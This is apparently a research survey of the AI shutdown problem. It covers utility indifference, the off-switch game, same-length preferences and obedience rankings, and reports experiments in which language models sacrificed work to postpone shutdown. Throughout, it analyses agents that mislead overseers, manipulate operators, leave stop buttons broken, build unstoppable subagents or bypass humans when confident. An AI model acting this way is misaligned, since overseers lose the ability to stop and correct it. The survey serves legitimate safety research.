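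Part of a reply can be found in Thornley's discussion of whether designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its button. They could reward the agent for leaving the button alone in every test they think of, but they could not be confident that it had learned a general aversion rather than a set of narrow ones. There are many other ways to interfere, such as persuading people with misleading arguments, setting up a decoy button or enlisting another agent. The aversion might also be too weak, lasting throughout training but giving way when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to pursue its goal. The same doubts apply to concern for human preferences. Thorstad's agent stops because this concern is broad and strong enough, and according to Thornley nobody understands AI systems well enough to check that it is. Experiments on current models, described in a later section,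 provide evidence only about the situations researchers have tried.

Thornley could also object to the timing in Thorstad's version, where the request comes before the agent decides what to do about the button. A real agent has usually been acting for some time before the request, and it may have influenced whether anyone makes one. An agent that reliably complies with shutdown requests may still learn to prevent them, just as a dog that reliably drops things on command may learn to eat them out of sight.

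The matter remains unsettled, partly because the two sides are arguing about different cases. Thorstad asks whether an agent would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe, and his point about evidence is strong in that case. An overseer under Article 14 will mostly interrupt a system for smaller reasons, such as a few odd credit scores. If such a request raised the agent's estimate of the probability of serious harm only from 1 to 2 percent, carrying on would still be worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 in the example above. The agent would stop only if it also gave enough weight to complying with the request itself.

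### Where the problem begins

These arguments apply only to some machines with an off-switch. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that simple agents are "straightforward" to program to stop, and that the problem arises only with autonomy and general intelligence. Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, as an example of a harmless case. It acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent, so it has a goal in the relevant sense. But it has no information about people's ability to shut it down and no way to prevent them from doing so, so whether it stops depends only on what they want.

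Both theorems of Soares and colleagues have the same limit, because they assume the agent has an available action that changes the probability of the button being pressed. MuZero and the bank's credit-scoring model have no such action, so the shutdown value is irrelevant for them. A software agent that can edit files and write to its overseer may have many. An enforced stop can remove some of these actions, but the incentive remains. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent smarter than its makers might get around limits that looked solid to them. They would prefer a system that never has the incentive to resist.

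## Utility indifference: making an agent neutral about being stopped

### Armstrong's detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose makers don't fully know its motivations. A person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the slightest sign that it is turning against them. The explosives don't change the AI's goals. If it wants to defect, it has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first, and Armstrong thinks a very intelligent AI would find this only slightly harder than defecting if the explosives weren't there.

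Now suppose the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. Seizing the detonator would gain it nothing and would complicate its plan, so the AI would probably defect without seizing it, and the person could still blow the AI up. Directly giving destruction the same utility as defection would require the designers to know the utility of defection, and Armstrong points out that if they knew it, they would simply set it to zero or minus infinity. He therefore looked for a correction that works even on a utility function nobody understands.

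The correction concerns one event, which either stops the AI or fails to occur. It has three steps:

1. Group together all possible worlds that have the same history up to the event.
2. In each group, calculate the average utility of the worlds with a stop and the average utility of the worlds without one, weighted by probability.
3. From the utility of every world with a stop, subtract the average for the stopped worlds and add the average for the matching worlds without a stop.

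Suppose an agent is copying customer records, and the job is worth 8 on average if no stop occurs. A stop between two batches leaves a result worth 2, and a stop in the middle of a batch leaves one worth 0. If both are equally likely, a stop is worth 1 on average. The correction subtracts that 1 and adds 8, which raises the two values to 9 and 7. Their average is now 8, the same as without a stop, and stopping between batches is still worth 2 more than stopping in the middle of one.

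If p is the probability of a stop, the agent's expected utility is p × 8 + (1 − p) × 8, which is 8 for any p. Armstrong proves that, until the event, an agent with the corrected utility function makes the same decisions whatever p is.

Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. If the agent worked out that one of the two outcomes was impossible, the correction could involve dividing zero by zero. He also doubted that people could sort all possible worlds into the right groups, and thought it could be dangerous to leave the sorting to the AI.

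### The correction applied to a stop button

Soares and colleagues adapted this idea to their model with a shutdown button. After a press, the agent gets the shutdown value plus a correction, which depends on what it did before the press:

correction = expected value of the work if nobody presses − expected shutdown value if somebody does

In the earlier example, the default action was worth 10 without a press, the two interfering actions were each worth 9, and shutdown was worth 0. The correction for the default action is 10 − 0 = 10, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10. For the misleading progress report, the correction is 9 and the expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0 + 9) = 9.

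| Action | Chance of no press | Expected utility without the correction | Expected utility with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Make a press less likely | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Make a press more likely | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The agent now chooses the default action. If it discovers that the job is worth twice as much, the corrected values become 20, 19 and 19, and its choice stays the same. The designers no longer have to keep the shutdown value inside a narrow range that depends on the value of the job. The agent still shuts down after the button is pressed, because by then the correction raises the value of every remaining action by the same amount.

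Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, such an agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press it. The agent at the start of this report gave up a careful method of moving records for a quick one because an operator might stop it. With the correction, the careful method is worth 8.2 again and the quick one 5, so the agent would choose the careful one.

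### Broken buttons and new subagents

An indifferent agent acts as if nobody will press its button, so it gains nothing from keeping the button working. Suppose a fault stops the button from halting the copying of records, and repairing it would take effort worth 0.1. Repairing the button is then worth 9.9 to the agent and leaving it broken is worth 10, so the agent leaves it broken. Soares and colleagues think a corrigible agent should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them. An indifferent agent has no reason to do either if it takes any effort.

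The designers cannot solve this by attaching a heavy penalty to a failed shutdown. Suppose the shutdown value is −100 whenever something keeps running after a press. The correction for leaving the button broken then becomes 10 − (−100) = 110, and after a press the agent gets −100 + 110 = 10, just as before. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on an AI alignment reference site, traces the problem to the minus sign in the correction. Because of that sign, anything that lowers the shutdown value raises the correction by the same amount.

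Subagents raise the same difficulty. If a subagent without a stop button adds 0.1 to the value of the job, building it is worth 10.1, so the agent builds it. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain is and however bad the failed shutdown would be. According to Arbital, an agent that could rewrite its own code would drop its shutdown function for the same reason.

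Indifference also conflicts with the Act's requirement that a system halt in a safe state. An agent that is copying records could keep a log of the ones it has moved, so that an interruption does no harm. If the log has no other use and keeping it reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, an indifferent agent won't keep it. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent prefers a clean halt, but by then it may be too late to arrange one.

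Soares and colleagues want the agent to keep itself and its subagents stoppable and otherwise to pursue its ordinary goal, but they see a tension between these two conditions. Keeping a system stoppable takes time and effort, and they leave open how much the agent should devote to it. An agent that put this above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues report that a later version of Armstrong's method avoids the problem with subagents but still leads agents to take bad gambles.

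### Pressing the button on bad news

The gambles come from another flaw in the correction. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent's work is worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the work's expected value given no press would be 10. The correction gives the agent the same value after a press, so the agent expects 10 with the arm and builds it, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

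In effect, the agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent without access to its own button might commit to destructive actions whenever its work goes badly, to make its programmers press the button. If it expected them to shut it down after what it regarded as very good news, it would have an incentive to change their minds. The correction therefore stops the agent from giving anything up just to make a press more or less likely, but leaves it with a reason to control when presses happen.

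A button differs from Armstrong's quantum measurement in this respect. An agent cannot make a quantum measurement depend on a coin toss, but an overseer's decision to press a button is supposed to depend on how the work is going.

Making the agent assume a fixed probability of a button press does not help. Arbital describes an agent that always treats this probability as 25 percent. Such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if the ticket had a 75 percent chance of winning.

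### Causal indifference

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a version, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference, that avoids several of these failures. The agent sums the value of its work in a case where nobody asks it to stop and its shutdown value in a case where somebody does. In both cases the model sets the request directly, regardless of what the agent has done. The agent therefore gains nothing by influencing the request, and building an arm that presses the button no longer seems to make heads more likely.

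Unlike utility indifference, this method does not compensate the agent for a bad shutdown. The table compares the two methods in the example, again with a shutdown value of −100 if anything keeps running after a press.

| Choice | Value of the work | Shutdown value | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a broken button alone | 10 | −100 | 10 | −90 |
| Repair it | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
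| Work without a subagent | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Build a subagent with no button | 10.1 | −100 | 10.1 | −89.9 |

The causally indifferent agent repairs the button and does not build the subagent, but only if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 0.05 would not justify a repair that lowers its utility by 0.1.

However, neither method gives the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt construct an example with an operator who wants to shut the system down half the time. Without manipulation, the operator requests a shutdown exactly when they want one, but manipulation prevents some of those requests. It also earns the agent a little extra reward, whatever the operator then does. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey every request they receive. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than the 0 from a system that always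 shuts down.

Indifference removes only the part of an incentive that comes from the prospect of being stopped. An agent may still mislead its overseer for other reasons, such as sending a flattering progress report because it brings in more work from a client. Similarly, making Armstrong's AI indifferent to the explosives did nothing to stop it from defecting.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

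So far, the designers have had to write the utility function themselves. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a narrower problem they called safe interruptibility. They asked whether an agent that learns from rewards will also learn to avoid being interrupted. According to Arbital's summary of their work, that depends on the learning rule.

Suppose a robot can take a route that earns 10, but a person interrupts it there half the time and it then earns nothing. Another route earns 8 without interruptions. A rule called Q-learning values each situation by the best action available in it, so the interruptions don't change its estimate of 10 and the robot keeps using the first route. Another rule, Sarsa, uses the actions the robot actually takes, so its estimate falls to 5 and the robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small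 change to Sarsa fixes this. The changed rule updates the estimate after an interruption as if the robot had gone on to take its best action.

Engineers can use this result to decide which algorithms to avoid. But it assumes that the agent cannot reason about itself or modify its own code. If a software agent reads in its instructions that an operator may stop it, it doesn't need to learn this from repeated interruptions.

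### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's approach drops the assumption that the agent can rank everything. Such an agent prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four, but has no preference between any long run and any short one. Having no preference is different from regarding the two runs as equally good. In the earlier example, a useful agent can regard the runs as equally good in at most six of the 36 pairs, but it can lack a preference in all 36.

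*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to train such agents. The agent faces the same situation many times, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a run length. It does best by varying the length at random and achieving as much as it can within each length. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never accepts a worse result at every possible length in order to change when it is likely to shut down.

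In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used this method on game-playing agents and language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their language-model results, and reran those experiments with larger models. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they trained four models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about when to shut down and how well to do a task. On new tasks, the trained models varied their choice of run length and almost always chose the better piece of work at each length.

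A harder test used situations unlike those in training. In one question, the model has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, after which its work would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, after which it would score 9. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent by writing a script that manages its runtime, but the effort lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, even though it makes the work worse whether the shutdown is early or late. An agent with the intended preferences would not write it. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models took such an action after ordinary training and after training for same-length preferences.

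| Model | Ordinary training | Same-length training | Ordinary training, small gain | Same-length training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

Training moved every model in the intended direction, especially where interfering gained little. It probably did more than make the answers random, because two models interfered less than 50 percent of the time on the small-gain questions, and all four still took the action at least 95 percent of the time when it improved their work and required no sacrifice. But on the main test, all four still made a sacrifice to postpone shutdown in about two thirds of their answers or more. The questions were also about imaginary shutdowns, and answers to such questions are easier to train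 and measure than behavior during a long programming job.

Thorstad uses these games to illustrate his objection about performance. Pressing a certain button prolongs the run, and an agent trained for same-length preferences presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra time offers. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run 100, this agent collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare its total only with the best possible for the run length it chose. They acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by usefulness, and plan to test the more ordinary kind. The objection is strongest where an agent ought to ask for more time, and matters less for a job whose length somebody else decides, such as a nightly batch of credit scores.

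Same-length preferences don't guarantee that subagents can be stopped either. According to a reply in the discussion published with the October version, such an agent would build subagents if doing so looked good enough at every run length. According to the same reply, exact copies of the agent would share its preferences, and the agent would not give up anything to hide them.

### Putting the stop command above everything else

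Another way to give up ordinary utility functions is to rank obedience above all other goals. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why a fixed bonus for obeying is not enough. If a job is worth at most 10, a bonus of 15 makes the agent stop when told to. But if the agent has three such jobs to finish, carrying on is worth 30, so it ignores the order. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of jobs, but then the agent could no longer tell good work from bad, since infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 4.

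They propose giving each outcome two numbers, one for obeying the command and one for the work, and having the agent compare the work numbers only if the obedience numbers are equal. An outcome of (1, 4) therefore beats (0, 30), and (1, 10) beats (1, 4). If the human's command is to keep running, the same rule prevents the agent from shutting itself down. They would build this priority into the agent because it is hard to learn from examples of human preferences. If the examples leave out what the human had ordered, the agent only learns whether people prefer shutdown more often than not.

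Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon say that this solves the shutdown problem. It does in their model, where the human's command is already fixed when the agent acts, but a real agent may have been influencing its overseer for hours before the command is given. If the designers also gave absolute priority to obeying future commands, the agent might sacrifice all its work for a tiny increase in the chance of obeying. This is the "at all costs" problem again. It is also unclear how to build a strict ranking into a language model, which has no utility function to edit.

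They recognise that absolute rules can go wrong under uncertainty. For example, a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing anyone could never drive a car. They think a shutdown command is clearer and easier to manage, as long as the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state, as a pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal and then making shutdown hard to reach. For example, its makers could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. An AI that cannot break the lock does the tasks. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which warns its makers of a dangerous ability. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI with an ordinary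 goal might keep gathering resources to make sure it has succeeded, whereas one that has shut down can do nothing more.

This approach deliberately drops the requirement that an agent should not try to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent trying to get itself shut down might do harm so that people would stop it. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks, partly because people who notice the AI trying to overpower them can let it shut down. But if the AI expects them to do that, it has a reason to try to overpower them.

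Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, treats the idea as a failsafe to add to other safety methods. The AI has shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as a secondary one. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI get out and press the button. Conitzer lists several ways this could fail. The AI might first build other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Its owners might restart it behind a stronger barrier each time it got out. Society might also come to depend on an AI that one day finds a way to shut itself down.

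In both proposals, the AI decides when to stop. This could complement the external interrupt that Article 14(4)(e) requires but couldn't replace it, because an overseer who notices odd credit scores needs to halt the system whether or not the system has learned to hack.

### Who keeps the button working

Utility indifference assumes that pressing the stop button will stop the agent, but it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Someone else has to repair the button, check that new subagents respond to it, and keep the records needed to stop the agent safely. The Act's duties on providers and deployers could help with this.

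However, requiring a stop button does not make the agent indifferent to it. Without the correction, the agent in the example gained by misleading its overseer even though its button worked every time.

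## The off-switch game: when an uncertain agent accepts being switched off

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its stop button working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a way to give it one. Their 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, models a robot whose only goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is unsure what they are. If the human switches the robot off, its plan was probably bad, so it has something to gain from leaving the switch alone.

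### A shared goal that only the human knows

The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework the same group published in 2016. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward behind it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this isn't enough for an assistant, because a robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted the inferred reward as its own would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In CIRL, the human and the robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot should then have the coffee ready while the person is washing. Since the human knows the robot is learning, they can also behave in ways that teach it.

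The off-switch game reduces this to a single decision. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, which may be positive or negative, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, and the human gets U.
- It can switch itself off, and the human gets 0.
- It can wait, which means showing the human its plan. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

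The game makes the strong assumption that the robot tries to maximize the human's expected payoff. The agent that moved customer records in the earlier example had a utility function only about records, so a stop order gave it no reason to doubt its plan.

### Why waiting pays with a perfect human

The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of its other two options:

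incentive to wait = expected value of waiting − the larger of (expected value of acting, 0)

Suppose the human never errs, and lets the action go ahead exactly when U is not negative. Waiting then improves on acting by the expected losses that the human prevents, and on switching off by the expected gains that the human lets through. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be good but could also be bad, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their first theorem, and compare it to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

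If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The incentive to wait is 6 − 2 = 4, the expected loss that the human prevents.

This also gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working. If the switch is broken, the human cannot stop the action, and waiting is worth only 2. The robot would give up as much as 4 to repair it, whereas the indifferent agent in the previous section would not give up even 0.1.

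The result depends on the human's decision being linked to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of its plan, leaving the switch connected would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to disable it.

### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. The robot waits only if this is more than 2, so e must be below 0.4. Most overseers could probably meet that condition, but it gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot bypasses the human if the error rate is above 5 percent.

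| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A larger possible loss makes it willing to wait for a less reliable human. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 95 percent sure waits for any human with an error rate below about 34 percent. It would therefore defer more readily on dangerous plans than on routine ones, provided its model includes the danger.

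Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to wait. A self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they derive a formula for the trade-off:

incentive to wait = variance of the robot's beliefs × how steeply the human's approval rises with U − size of the average U × probability that the human overrules the robot

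The final product is what the robot would lose if the human intervened at random. In the toddler example, the variance is small because the car's task is clear, and the toddler's approval hardly depends on U.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the bell-curve assumption and allows the robot any beliefs. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each of those two cases. For the robot that is 95 percent sure, acting without waiting is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. If an overseer catches every bad action but also stops 6 percent of good ones, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.94 × 10 = 8.93, so the robot bypasses the overseer. If the overseer never stops a good action but misses half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25,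 so the robot waits. A confident robot thus has more reason to evade a cautious overseer than a careless one, which is a difficulty for a law that lets overseers stop a system on a hunch.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make a robot do better by not asking. In its example, a robot, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob regards every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she would accept the hotel 90 percent of the time, at an average value of 45. But if there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Alice might be deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her.

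Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice's answer has a 2 percent chance of being misleading, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. In the off-switch game, a robot that waits must also let the human's decision stand.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from the orders and acts on its best estimate. If the second robot has a correct model, it never does worse on average, and it does better unless the human's orders are always optimal. But it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows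 only the optimal orders.

### Robots with a wrong model

The argument for disobedience depends on the robot's estimates being accurate. Suppose the action in the example has a 60 percent chance of being good, but the robot is 95 percent sure of it. With a human who errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is actually worth 5 and acting is worth 2. The robot calculates 8.5 for waiting and 9 for acting, so it acts, and the human is 3 worse off on average. The robot has the least incentive to leave the switch alone when it is confident and wrong, which is also when an overseer needs the switch most.

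In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot that ignores human orders because of a single programming error. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human prefers. One time in ten, the robot's reward function has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it values that action more under either preference. Overall, the error produces the −50 outcome 5 percent of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it.

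Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else, for an average value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the average turns negative again if the robot can avoid the point where the human can give the command. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore it.

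Milli and colleagues also looked for ways to protect against wrong models. In their simulations, a robot obeyed too little when its model lacked some features the human cared about. When its model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend richer models and a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether its model can explain the orders. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying.

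Carey describes a fault that this check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. The robot will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial and do harm afterwards. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will pass the trial and then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

More learning doesn't necessarily help. A robot that has learned everything it can may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. Researchers call this problem fully updated deference, and Freedman and Gleave (2022) discuss it in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. For example, if the robot has wrongly become certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may attribute their request for chocolate to a cognitive bias.

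Neth thinks this undermines the game's main attraction. Designers cannot write down human preferences correctly, and the hope was that they wouldn't have to, because the robot would always defer. But if the robot defers only when it starts with suitable probabilities, the designers have to get those probabilities right instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

### Information that only one side has

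In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. The overseer of a software agent often doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a human who wants an assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

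| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can decide only by the version number. The best policy is then to stop the code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. When the assistant waits, the human can infer that the code is new, and stops it on version 1.0. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 on average. The best policy can therefore require the assistant to bypass the human in some cases, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal.

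Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can report everything it has observed. However, partial improvements in what the human knows or what the assistant can report can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They acknowledge that bypassing the human in these games gives the human the highest payoff, by definition, but it still concerns them because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about.

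Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a separate condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. An agent that can read its user's files and messages probably doesn't meet this condition.

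### Longer games and the cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds. Suppose one action is worth −1 and another +1, and the robot proposes the bad one first. The human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find a better one, so it stays on.

They fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which means the robot should drop the plan but keep running. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that none of its other plans is worth carrying out either, so it has no incentive to stay on. The Act's stop clause mentions both kinds of control, though it may let a provider supply only one.

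Asking also takes up the human's time. If we subtract 1 for each question in the earlier example, asking is worth only 8.5, so the robot that is 95 percent sure will act without asking, even if the human never makes mistakes. Freedman and Gleave doubt that anyone would want a household robot that asked whether to shut off before picking up each mug.

Designers could make the robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The loss would therefore be greatest for agents with many options, which may be the hardest to oversee.

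Neth adds that some agents would not value the information. The theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Correct updating is also too demanding to compute in general, so real agents would only approximate it.

### How much the defenders claim

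Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that games of this kind are above all an analytical tool, which can help researchers see what to aim for but not how to build it. He said that designing a current AI system as the solution to such a game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough. The gap between the model and real systems remains. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

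According to Freedman and Gleave, the researchers behind CIRL never believed that it would produce deference under the errors Carey introduced. They also find that when their own robots ignore a shutdown order, the robots usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected. This is reassuring about robots that stay on to look for a better plan, but less so about robots with a wrong model, since Carey's faulty robot does carry out the rejected plan. Neth objects that a single failure could be irreversible, as with a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

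Thorstad, who calls CIRL a standard solution to the shutdown problem, suggests letting people express how strong their concerns are. The numbers from the example support this. Suppose a robot is 95 percent sure that its plan is good when it receives a stop order from someone who errs 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is good falls to about 68 percent, so carrying on is still worth about 3.6. If the order comes with reasons that reduce the chance of a mistake to 1 percent, the probability falls to about 16 percent and carrying on is worth about −6.8, so the robot prefers to stop.

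Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts deference directly into the agent's utility function instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The function has separate parts for deferring, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task, weighted in a strict order of priority. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the one-round game with private information. But having designers build in deference raises the same difficulty for language models as the strict ranking of obedience over work in the previous section.

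Neth doubts that any proof will settle the matter. Proofs that make strong assumptions about how agents reason give strong guarantees, but these may not apply to real agents. Proofs with weaker assumptions cover more agents but guarantee little.

### What changes if the robot cannot bypass the stop

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define acting in this game as any action that bypasses human oversight. That includes disabling the off switch, which they give as an example, as well as going ahead without asking. So whenever the robot in the original game prefers acting to waiting, it does so because it has a way to bypass the human.

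If the robot cannot bypass the stop, it can no longer act without the human's approval and must either wait or switch itself off. If it is 95 percent sure of its action and the human errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 8.5 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot waits. It would have acted if it could, because acting is worth 9. The human can now stop the robot even if it is overconfident or has a low opinion of the human's judgement. The off-switch game therefore models what happens when the stop device that the law requires can fail. A software agent that can edit its own stop script could cause such a failure, but the bank's credit-scoring model could not.

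An ordinary stop button would not completely remove the agent's option to act without waiting for the human. When the agent waits in the game, the human sees its plan in advance, and nothing happens until they decide. An overseer under Article 14 may be watching a system that is already at work, and an agent could finish a harmful step before anyone reacts. To reproduce the game's waiting move, a provider would have to make the agent ask for approval before important steps and enforce this with software the agent doesn't control, which could, for example, withhold the database password until the overseer agrees. The overseer would still depend on the agent's description of its plan, whereas the human in the original game knows the action's value without being told.

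## Obedience, vigilance and caution: three conditions for a useful stop

Even a stop that the system cannot bypass may do little good, because the overseer may press the button too late or the halt may itself cause an accident. Carey and Everitt therefore study the stop together with the person who uses it. They name three conditions, obedience, vigilance and caution, and prove that the human does not lose on average if all three hold.

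### What the conditions guarantee

In the model, H = 0 means that the human asks the system to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system and all its subagents have stopped. U is the value of the outcome to the human, and U₀ is what that value would be if the system shut down. P stands for probability and E for expected value.

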